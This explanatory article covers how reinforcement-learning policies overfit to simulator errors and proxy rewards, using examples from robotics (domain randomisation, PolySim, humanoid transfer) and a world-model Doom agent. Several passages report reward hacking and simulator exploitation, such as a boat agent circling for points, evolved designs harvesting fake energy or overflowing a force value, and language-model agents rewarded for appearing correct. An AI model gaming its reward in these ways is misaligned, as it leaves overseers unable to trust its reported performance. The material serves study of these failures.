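# Overfitting to simulators and reward proxies in reinforcement learning, and what happens on transfer

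## What it means for a policy to fit its simulator or its reward too closely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, programs to play games, and language models to do programming tasks.

A program often trains in a different environment from the one it will work in, and its reward often measures something slightly different from what the engineers want. A walking robot may learn inside a physics simulator. A warehouse robot may earn reward for each parcel it moves, although the owner also wants the parcels intact. If the program learns behaviour that scores well only because of an error in the simulator or the reward, it has overfitted to that error. Its scores stay high during training but fall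 on transfer, when engineers use the trained program in a different environment.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe such a problem mathematically as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the textbook definition, which has six parts. For example, a robot might have to carry a cup of coffee across an office.

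- S is the set of states. A state records whatever matters for what happens next, such as the robot's position, its speed and the level of the coffee.
- A is the set of actions, here the commands to the motors.
- T is the transition rule. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the office, physics fixes this rule. In a simulator, a program does.
- d₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
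- r is the reward function. It assigns a number r(s, a) to each action in each state, perhaps +1 for a delivered cup and −1 for a spill.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards.

The agent is the program that acts, and its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose each action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of its discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

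There is a second way to write J(π), and it makes the trouble easier to see. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the discounted visit count F(s, a): how often, on average, the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of r(s, a) × F(s, a).

The designer sets the rewards, and the visit counts depend on both the policy and the transition rule. An error in either the rewards or the visit counts changes J, and the designer's intentions do not appear in the formula.

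### Why designers train on substitutes

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. For the coffee robot, it might be to deliver hot coffee promptly without alarming the staff. Nobody has a formula for how alarmed the staff are, so the designer writes a proxy reward, a function that a computer can evaluate at every step, and trains the robot on that.

Sometimes the true objective is easy to write but hard to learn from. For chess, the notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* recommend a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A beginner that loses every game receives −1 each time and learns little. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards the goal, such as a bonus for capturing a piece. The notes warn against this bonus because the program may then pursue captures even if it loses the game.

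Even a small bonus can do damage. Suppose a chess program earns 1 for checkmate and 0.01 for every move on which it holds a winning position, with γ = 0.999 and no rule that forces a draw. Holding the position forever is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.999) = 10, while winning is worth 1, so the best policy never wins. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies the conditions under which even slightly confusing means with ends causes severe misalignment. The highly rewarded states, like checkmate, must be ones the agent cannot visit often, and there must be other states that it can visit often, which carry little true reward but are valuable as steps towards the highly rewarded ones.

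Simulators are useful because learning by trial and error takes many trials, and Levine and colleagues point out that real trials are expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine. A simulated robot can fall without damaging anything. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the dominant practice is to measure the robot's physical properties, train a policy in simulation, and run it on the hardware with no further training.

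Every simulator simplifies reality, and Aljalbout and colleagues list many of the resulting differences, including robot limbs that bend but are simulated as rigid, contacts that stick and slip, and batteries whose voltage drops under load. They distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which are often confused. The reality gap is the difference between the two environments. The performance gap is the difference between a given policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, and "sim-to-real gap" refers to this when it means a loss of performance. A policy can be robust enough to work despite a large reality gap, so success does not require a perfect simulator.

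### Three faults that look alike on transfer

When a policy scores well in training but fails in its target environment, the setting where it has to work, the cause could be any of at least three different faults.

Model exploitation occurs when a policy's high score depends on an error in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe policies that do well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". For example, someone who learns to drive in a video game where tyres never lose their grip will find that the fastest way round a corner is at full speed, but would crash doing the same on a wet road. The goal of driving quickly without crashing was sound, and the game measured success correctly under its own physics, but those physics were wrong. Formally, training and reality differ only in the transition function T. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement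 Learning with Control Variates* (2026) sets up its problem this way, with two MDPs that match in everything except the transition function.

The reward may also be wrong. A call centre that pays its staff for each call they close will get short calls, some of which end when the employee hangs up on a difficult customer. A more accurate simulator would not fix this, because the fault is in the measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy reward but does badly on the true objective. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training language-model agents on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a completed task.

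The simulator and the reward can also both be right in training and still leave the intended goal ambiguous. Suppose a dog gets a treat each morning for bringing in the newspaper, which is always the only thing on the front step. One day a parcel is there too, and the dog brings the parcel. Its owner never rewarded the wrong act, but "bring the newspaper" and "bring what is on the step" had always earned the same treats, so the training favoured neither. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The standard example is a game agent that learned to collect a coin at the end of the level and still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere.

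*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Langosco and colleagues' distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal. Both can follow from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. An agent whose capability fails acts ineffectively, like a dog that stares at the parcel and brings nothing, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised competently pursues the wrong goal.

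A task metric can help an engineer tell overfitting to the simulator from overfitting to the reward. This is a measure of success separate from the training reward, such as a human count of cups delivered without a spill.

- If the return is high and the task metric is already poor inside the simulator, the reward is the likely culprit.
- If both look good in simulation and the metric collapses in the real office, under conditions that training covered, suspicion falls on the simulator.
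- If the failure appears only in a new kind of situation, and the simulator reproduces it there with the reward function correctly registering a failure, then training did not settle what the policy should do in such situations.

Real cases mix these faults. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training on "distinguishing" levels, which are game levels where the true goal and its look-alike call for different behaviour. The method assumes a reliable reward on those levels, but the paper acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that the ambiguous goal can be viewed as exploitation of a wrong model of deployment, rather than as a separate fault. In the dog example, the owner had, in effect, a bad model of what turns up on front steps. This view is fair, but the remedies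 still differ, because the dog needed a few mornings with a parcel on the step, not a more accurate simulation of newspapers.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Small errors in a simulator make some policies score too high and others too low. These errors tend to roughly cancel out for a policy picked at random, but not for the policy that scores highest, because its score is more likely to be too high.

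If a simulator scores 100 policies, each truly worth 50 points, with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, its scores are unbiased and about two thirds of them fall within 10 points of the true value. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 as the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The policy with the highest score will therefore average about 50 + 25 = 75 points in simulation, even though it is worth 50 in reality.

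Searching over more candidates raises the average score that the simulator or proxy predicts for the best one. The larger entries here come from a formula for the average maximum of n draws, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, given in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

| Policies tried | Average score of the best one in simulation | Its true worth |
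|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 10,000 | a little over 88 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 50 |

Everything above 50 in the middle column is error. A better simulator reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Halving the standard deviation to 5 lowers the top score among 100 candidates from 75 to about 63, but searching about two million candidates raises it back to 75.

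Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the robotics version the simulation optimisation bias and show that it arises even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased. In their example, a catapult passenger is on either Mars or Venus, does not know which, and must use the record of n earlier landings to set the spring so that the expected flight is as low as possible. The setting that looks best weights each planet by how often it appears in that record, so a chance run of Mars landings produces a setting that suits Mars too well.

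The 100-policy example simplifies real training in two ways. First, real policies differ in quality, so selection does some good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If the true worth of the 100 policies also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 around 50, the winner scores about 85 and is really worth about 68. Its score is about 17 too high, but it is still well above the average policy. Second, a training run does not draw its candidates independently. It moves in small steps through similar policies that share many of the same errors, so a million steps are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws.

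However, the example assumes that the simulator is equally reliable for every policy. Suppose that 50 ordinary policies are each worth 50, with simulator errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Another 50 strange policies are worth only 20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 30 because they rely on motions that the simulator handles badly. The highest-scoring ordinary policy then scores about 72, and the highest-scoring strange one about 87. The engineer will usually pick a strange policy, worth 20, whereas choosing at random would give 35 on average. Optimisation does harm here because the simulator's errors are largest for the worst policies.

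### How this differs from ordinary overfitting

All machine learning runs some risk of this kind. A program that learns to recognise cats from 1,000 photographs may rely on coincidental features of those photographs. The standard check is to hold some photographs back and test the program on them. This works because the held-back photographs come from the same source as the rest, and the program's answers do not affect which photographs it sees.

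The visit counts F depend on the policy π, so each change to the policy changes the states in which the simulator and the reward function have to be right. Suppose a world has 100 states and the true reward is 1 at every step. The proxy reward is correct in 99 of the states and 10 too high in the other. With γ = 0.9, a policy that divides its time evenly among the states has a true return of 10 and a measured return of 11. An engineer who checked the proxy on that policy's data would find it right 99 times out of 100. A policy that has learned to go to the faulty state and stay there also has a true return of 10, but its measured return is about 110 because it spends nearly all its time where the same proxy is wrong.

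A wrong transition rule distorts the visit counts by including visits to rewarding states that the policy would never reach in reality. A learned simulator, which is a neural network trained to predict what happens next, is also least reliable where it has the least training data. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that the learned policy "often exploits regions where scarce training data is available". *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) still lists this as the known weakness of training on model-generated experience.

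Accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence about a new policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that, for decision rules in general, optimisation can systematically exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that accuracy, stability, calibration and even an evaluation model trained on held-out data are not enough to rule out spurious gains. In the example of the 100 policies, another thousand episodes in the same simulator would again give the winner 75, because the error comes from the simulator, not from chance in the episodes. A second simulator with independent errors would score it at about 50 and reveal the mistake, but one that shared the first simulator's simplified friction would repeat much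 of the error.

Fresh data from the states the policy now visits does help. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends running the policy in the real world whenever it exploits an error in the learned model, then adding the results to the data and retraining the model. This requires the expensive real-world trials that the simulator was meant to avoid, and each retrained policy may move into another region where data are sparse.

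## Robots trained in physics simulators

A physics simulator computes how bodies move by calculating the forces on them at each small time step. Some of the best-known cases of model exploitation come from researchers who combined such simulators with evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of designs, keep the best, and copy them with random changes. Evolutionary algorithms work differently from reinforcement learning, but both favor whatever scores highest.

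### Evolved exploits and early remedies

In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of such cases. In one, researchers evolved simulated soft-bodied creatures to travel quickly. The simulator checked for collisions only once per time step, so a body could sink into the floor between checks. The simulator then pushed it back out, and creatures evolved to gain free energy from this push. In another case, an algorithm evolved braking systems for aircraft that catch a cable on landing, with better scores for putting less force on the aircraft and pilot. Some of the evolved systems applied a force so large that it overflowed the memory used to store it and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.

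*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to newer kinds of machine learning with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. It separates systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment from those that game the reward. Such collections show that exploits happen but can't be used to estimate how often, because people don't submit anecdotes about simulators that worked.

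In 1995, the evolutionary roboticists Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tried to reduce simulator exploits by adding random noise to the simulated sensors and motors of a small wheeled robot. An exploit often needs a precise coincidence, such as a foot meeting the floor at exactly the wrong moment for the collision check, and noise makes that coincidence hard to repeat. Controllers transferred best when the noise matched the level measured on the real robot. When the noise was twice that level, evolution could produce behaviour that depended on it.

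Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux later gave each controller two scores, one for its performance in simulation and one for how closely its real behaviour was likely to match the simulation. They ran a few controllers on the physical robot and used the results to estimate the second score for the rest. The search could then avoid behaviour that the simulator modelled inaccurately, without requiring changes to the simulator.

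### What simulators get wrong

The motion of a walking robot depends on its inertia, gravity, the torque from its motors, the forces where its feet meet the ground, and disturbances such as a push. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reviews how simulators misrepresent these factors. A policy trained in simulation can learn to rely on each of these errors.

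Contact is especially hard to simulate. When a real foot lands, the materials deform, and the foot may stick, slip or lift off. Some simulators treat both surfaces as rigid, which captures the sudden change from sticking to slipping but takes a lot of computing. Others treat the contact as a spring with a damper. A badly tuned spring can exaggerate the impact or absorb too much energy, and a policy trained on a floor that absorbs too much may learn to stamp its feet without having to handle a bounce. Soft ground is also slow to simulate, so policies often train on hard, flat floors. Bao and colleagues report that these policies fail on carpet and grass.

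Simulators often use a fixed value for friction, although real friction changes with speed, moisture and wear. If the value is too high, a policy can learn to lean into turns in a way that would make a real robot's foot slide. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the corresponding failure in robot hands as an unexpected slip or an unstable grasp.

Many simulators also assume that a motor instantly delivers whatever torque the policy requests. In a real electric motor, torque is proportional to current, and current takes time to build up. A spinning motor also generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so less torque is available at high speed. Bao and colleagues warn that leaving out these limits encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed. For example, a simulated robot can wait until the last moment to catch itself from falling, because its motors always deliver full torque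 immediately.

Delays in sensors, communication links and motor electronics cause similar trouble. A policy trained without delay will correct for a lean that has already changed by the time the robot's motors respond. A robot that makes 125 decisions a second makes one every 8 milliseconds, so a delay of 10 milliseconds is longer than the gap between decisions.

Finally, numerical integration, which advances the simulation from one time step to the next, creates errors even when all the physical parameters are correct. The simplest method assumes that speed and force stay constant during a step. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01, the energy grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7-fold in a second.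 A simulated robot with springy joints could use this false energy to walk. Current simulators use more stable methods, but they still trade accuracy for speed.

### Domain randomisation, step by step

An engineer who doesn't know the exact friction of a floor can train the policy on many different values. This is domain randomisation, and Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, set out the standard version as an algorithm:

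1. Choose the simulator parameters to vary, such as friction and motor strength.
2. Set a lower and an upper limit for each one.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter, with all values between the limits equally likely, and build a simulator with those values.
4. Run the policy in that simulator and adjust it to increase the return.
5. Repeat with new values.

If ξ stands for one set of drawn values, training maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over all the sets that the ranges allow. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one more draw. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, list the ranges that they used as a baseline for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. The main ones were:

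| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of each body part | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Centre of mass of each part | shifted by up to 3 cm |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| Extra damping in the joints | 0 to 2.9 N·m·s/rad |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 10 milliseconds |
| Random pushes | up to 0.5 m/s |

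Averaging removes the advantage of many exploits, but the gait with the best average may not be the best one for the real floor. Suppose friction can take ten equally likely values. A finely tuned gait earns 100 points at the default value and falls at the other nine, for an average of 10. A careful gait earns 60 at every value. A third gait earns 80 at nine values and falls at the slipperiest, for an average of 72. Training only at the default value selects the finely tuned gait, while domain randomisation selects the third. If the real floor has the default friction, the third gait earns 20 points less than the finely tuned one would. If the real floor is the slipperiest, the third gait falls, while the careful one would stay upright. Robust optimisation, which maximises the worst-case score instead of the average, would select the careful gait.

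A policy with memory can partly avoid this compromise because it can infer from its last few movements that the floor is slippery and change its gait. Bao and colleagues describe a memory-based policy that transferred to the two-legged robot Cassie without further training. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) object that such methods only pick the best match from the conditions seen in training. Even with that limit, picking the best match is much better than using one gait for every floor.

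Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, while ranges that are too wide may make the task impossible or the policy overcautious. Bao and colleagues recommend measuring the robot first and using the measurement uncertainty to set the limits. Mehta and colleagues describe engineers adjusting the ranges by trial and error after a failed transfer. Language models can also propose ranges, as in the DrEureka system.

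OpenAI made the method famous with a five-fingered robot hand, which it trained in simulation in 2018 to turn a block to requested orientations. On the physical hand, the policy trained with full randomisation achieved a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without randomisation. Learning the task in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomisation and about 3 years without it. In 2019, the hand solved the hardest Rubik's cube scrambles in 20% of trials, with a conventional algorithm choosing the moves. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the training program for this project automatically widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved.

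Mehta and colleagues addressed a different weakness, that uniform sampling gives easy settings as much training time as hard ones. In their simulated Moon lander, engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, and weaker engines made landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on all of it.

Active domain randomisation searches for simulator settings that are difficult for the agent. Several sampling programs propose settings, and the agent runs in both the proposed simulators and the default one. A classifier then predicts from the recorded movements which kind of simulator produced them. The samplers receive a reward when the classifier is correct, because this suggests that the new setting has changed the agent's behaviour, and they then propose similar settings more often.

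A simulator setting can also change the agent's behaviour by making the task impossible. When the researchers first let engine strength go as low as 6, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak to land safely, and the agent learned poor policies. The sampling pattern revealed the mistake in simulation, before anyone built a robot based on it.

The researchers then tested the method on a small robot arm, without retraining. The arm had to reach targets under different torque settings and push a puck whose slipperiness varied. For each method and setting, five trained policies attempted 25 goals each, for a total of 125 trials. Active sampling matched or beat uniform sampling, and its results varied less. This consistency matters because an engineer usually deploys only one policy.

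### Errors that no parameter can express

Domain randomisation can only produce physics that the simulator's equations allow. Cha and colleagues show that any change to mass, friction or damping has the same effect as adding extra torque at the joints. Varying these parameters therefore trains the policy against a particular set of extra torques. If the difference between the simulator and the real robot falls outside that set, widening the parameter ranges may not help.

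Their alternative adds the torque directly. At the start of each episode, they draw random weights for a small neural network that converts the robot's current state into an extra torque of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint. They never train this network, which distorts the physics consistently within an episode but differently in each one. They apply the distortion to half of the simulated robots during training.

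To test the idea, the researchers trained policies in one simulator and ran them in another, where they added a spring to every joint. None of the policies had been trained with such springs, and the usual parameters cannot reproduce them. For comparison, they also tested a third method, random force injection, which perturbs the joints with random biases and noise. They commanded all the robots to walk forward at 0.8 m/s.

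| Training method | Normal joints | Joint damping and friction at their limits | Springs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random force injection | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random neural-network torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With springs added, two of the three policies trained by domain randomisation collapsed and the third did not move forward. However, these policies had walked at only about half the commanded speed before the springs were added. That slow start may be specific to this experiment, because domain randomisation had a typical speed error of only 0.20 m/s in a separate test with normal joints. The new method also lost more than half its speed with the springs, so it was a partial success at best.

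The same policies performed much better with parameters slightly outside their training ranges. When the researchers widened the ranges by 10% and varied the friction further, the success rate fell only from 94.1% to 89.5% with domain randomisation and from 99.7% to 98.4% with the new method. Making a leg somewhat heavier is a mild extrapolation, whereas adding a spring changes the form of the equations.

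The physical robot showed a similar pattern. Policies from all three methods transferred to an uneven, slippery laboratory floor without retraining and followed commands about equally well. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation fell, while some trained with random forces and all trained with neural-network torques got across. The new method still requires someone to choose the maximum torque, but no one had to anticipate the mat during training.

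### Changing the physics engine

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates forces and motion. Varying friction within one engine doesn't change its contact model or integration method, so a policy can still overfit to them. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 recorded human motions in one simulator and testing it in others. An attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the success rates.

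| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

A policy that succeeded almost every time in IsaacSim failed almost every time in MuJoCo. The robot, the motions and the intended physics were the same in both simulators, and the researchers had matched friction, gravity and motor settings as closely as the simulators allowed. The policy's success rate in IsaacSim was therefore a very poor predictor of its performance elsewhere.

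PolySim trains a single policy in several simulators at once. After training in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, the policy succeeded in MuJoCo about 56% of the time. Lei and colleagues report a gain of 52.8%, but this is the percentage-point gain over training in IsaacSim alone, the worst single simulator. The gain over IsaacGym, the best one, is 6.4 points. Adding simulators doesn't always help. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave a 10% success rate in MuJoCo, slightly lower than training in Genesis alone.

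Training in the simulators one after another worked poorly, apparently because the policy forgot what it had learned in the earlier ones. Training in all three in parallel took little extra time, at 5.0 seconds per iteration compared with 4.7 for the slowest simulator alone.

Lei and colleagues also give a proof that a mixture of simulators can have a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one, assuming that some weighted mixture is closer to real physics than every individual simulator. A mixture can't correct an error that all the simulators share, such as making the floor too hard. The proof also blends the simulators at every time step, whereas PolySim keeps each simulated robot in one engine, so the proof supports the general idea more than the training procedure. The policies worked on a physical G1 without retraining, but the paper gives no success rates for those trials, and the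 policies had also trained with ordinary domain randomisation.

In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward method developed in one simulator would work in another. The method adjusts penalties during training to make a humanoid walk more smoothly, as measured by joint acceleration. In one long run in MuJoCo, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. In IsaacLab, a different simulator, the reduction was only 2.2%, which could be due to chance. Making the smoothness penalty 50 to 60 times larger didn't restore the benefit.

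When the researchers repeated the MuJoCo comparison from scratch with three random seeds, the reduction was only 7.2% and not statistically significant. There may have been little benefit to transfer in the first place, so the failure to transfer does not show that the method overfitted to MuJoCo.

Their experiment on the time step is more informative. MuJoCo normally divided each step of 0.015 seconds into five smaller ones. The researchers retrained the policy with a single step of 1/60 of a second and kept its decision rate the same. Joint acceleration became nearly five times worse. They attribute this to brief spikes in the contact forces, which the smaller steps had averaged out. The reward was therefore penalising a quantity that came partly from the integration method, and a weight tuned for one simulator would be badly wrong in another. Some of the change may also come from how acceleration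 was measured rather than how the robot moved.

Moving the reward to the Unitree G1 introduced a simpler mistake. The original humanoid earned a bonus for staying alive as long as its body was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1's body is 0.793 metres high when it stands, so it could never earn the bonus. After this was corrected, the average improvement across 38 settings was 1.7%, again not significant.

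### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Engineers can try to make the simulator resemble their particular robot instead of preparing a policy for many possible robots. In system identification, they run the same commands on the robot and in simulation, then adjust simulator parameters such as mass and friction until the simulated motion matches the real one. If no parameter setting fits, they can train a neural network to add a correction to the simulator's output or to the motor commands.

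It is difficult to compare a walking robot with its simulation moment by moment, because a tiny difference in the first step can put the two in completely different positions a few seconds later, even if the simulator is nearly right. Dao and Fern therefore ignore the order of events and compare how often each value of joint angle, joint speed and motor command occurs. For each quantity, they sort the real and simulated measurements and average the differences between the sorted pairs. If the real knee's angles were 12, 22 and 32 degrees and the simulated knee's were 30, 10 and 20, the difference would be 2 degrees. The real measurements come from the robot's own sensors, so the method doesn't need a motion-capture studio.

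They tested the method on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They attached a spring to one leg and recorded 64 walks of four seconds each, a little over four minutes of data. An optimiser then adjusted a small neural network, which added torque to the affected joint in simulation, until the simulated measurements resembled the real ones. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

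Before the correction, a command to walk forward at 1 m/s for four seconds left the robot 2 metres short of its target. Afterwards, it was about 18 cm short. It could also walk sideways at full speed in a direction that had previously made it fall, although the successful walks in that direction in the data were all slower. In a second experiment, the unmodified robot walked on its hind legs. The new policy reduced its forward drift from 1.2 metres to 0.2 metres when it was told to move sideways in one direction, but drift increased slightly for some turning commands.

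Whether a correction to the simulator helps depends on its form. In simulated tests with a springy joint, adjusting only friction and the motors' rotational inertia made the retrained policies much worse than the original. When only those two properties differed, adjusting them worked almost perfectly, while the neural networks didn't help because they were harder to fit. An engineer has to guess what kind of error the simulator contains before fitting a correction, just as someone using domain randomisation has to guess what to vary.

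Dao and Fern had no success with Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. Their starting policy walked backwards in simulation but fell every time on the real robot, so they had no recordings of successful backward walking. The optimisation couldn't reproduce the fall in simulation, and retrained policies fell in the same way. Adding the falls to the data wouldn't have solved the problem, because a robot can fall in many ways and many incorrect changes to the physics would also make a simulated robot fall.

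Simulator adaptation therefore works best when the first policy is already fairly good. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get useful data when it isn't. The simulator is used to train a set of exploration policies, because poking an object in various ways requires less precision than moving it to an exact place. These policies then gather data on the real robot, which learns the task from that data. In a puck-pushing task with a robot arm, this approach succeeded in all six trials, while a policy transferred directly from simulation failed in all six. Only the first approach learned from real experience, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that a simulator too inaccurate to teach a task can still be accurate enough to teach exploration. Exploring is much riskier with a humanoid, which can fall over, than with an arm on a table.

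### Whether domain randomisation is enough

Critics of domain randomisation argue that it protects only against simulator errors that someone anticipated, and that it makes policies cautious. Bao and colleagues, who recommend the method, concede that the resulting policies are often conservative and brittle in unfamiliar conditions. The springs and the gym mat are good evidence for the first criticism, and PolySim provides some more. On one motion, policies trained in a single engine with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in MuJoCo only 10% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained in three engines.

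However, many robots trained in simulation have worked without retraining. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots on difficult terrain, robot hands, and drones that beat human champions in races. The drones are a strong counterexample to the criticism that these policies are too cautious, since a cautious drone would not win races. The drones' engineers combined domain randomisation with careful system identification. Bao and colleagues recommend this combination because an accurate starting point allows narrower randomisation ranges, so the policy doesn't have to handle unrealistic variations of the robot. Engineers working on the four-legged robot ANYmal took the same approach, measuring its main properties and heavily randomising those that were hard to model, such as friction.

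So the caution comes largely from ignorance about the robot, and measurement can reduce it. The first complaint is harder to answer because successful demonstrations mostly take place in conditions the engineers anticipated. Ordinary domain randomisation would also have looked successful on TOCABI if nobody had tested the robot on the mat.

Engineers can check how far to trust their simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one test that replays the real robot's recorded actions in simulation and measures how far the two motions diverge. Another test runs several policies in both settings and calculates the correlation between their simulated and real scores. If the correlation is low, improvements in simulation may not carry over to the real robot, even if it currently performs well. A high correlation supports trusting the simulator only for policies like those tested, so the final policy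 still needs a real trial.

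## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings, so it needs no equations of motion. It is useful where those equations are unknown or too slow to solve, as with folding cloth. To train a policy inside one, a program gives the network the current state and the policy's action, uses the network's prediction as the next state, and repeats. Researchers call such a run an imagined rollout.

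A learned simulator can be wrong in ways that nobody chose, such as objects vanishing or moving by themselves. Errors in a physics simulator usually come from a simplification that an engineer can identify, such as a floor that is too hard.

### The Doom agent that stopped monsters from firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. It earns one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The level counts as solved when the agent's average score over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750.

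The agent consists of three networks:

- The vision network compresses each video frame into 64 numbers. It has about 4.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- The memory network, with about 1.7 million parameters, predicts the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the agent's action and an internal record of earlier frames. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die.
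- The controller chooses the action. It has only 1,088 parameters and computes a weighted sum of the 64 numbers and the memory network's internal record.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random, and trained the vision and memory networks on them. The memory network then replaced the game, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the controller that survived longest in the simulated games. The controller played the real game only after this training was finished.

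In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing in some of the imagined games. When a fireball began to form, the agent made it disappear by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The memory network had learned from random play, so it had few examples of such deliberate movements and predicted their effects badly.

The controller could also read the memory network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. It could respond directly to the numbers that determined whether a fireball would appear, which a human player who sees only the screen cannot do.

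### Why randomness helped, and why too much hurt

The memory network predicts a probability distribution over what happens next. The distribution can include very different outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often it draws the less likely outcomes. If there are two possible outcomes and the first has probability p, the temperature changes the first outcome's odds from p/(1 − p) to (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/τ.

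Suppose the network gives a fireball a 10% chance at a temperature of τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, the chance falls to about 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 to about 3 in 10 billion. At τ = 1.3, it rises to almost 16%. A higher temperature also adds random variation to each outcome, so fireballs fly less predictably.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games.

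| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | not applicable | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the simulator didn't fire, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum of 2,100, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. In the real game, the agent scored slightly lower than one moving at random.

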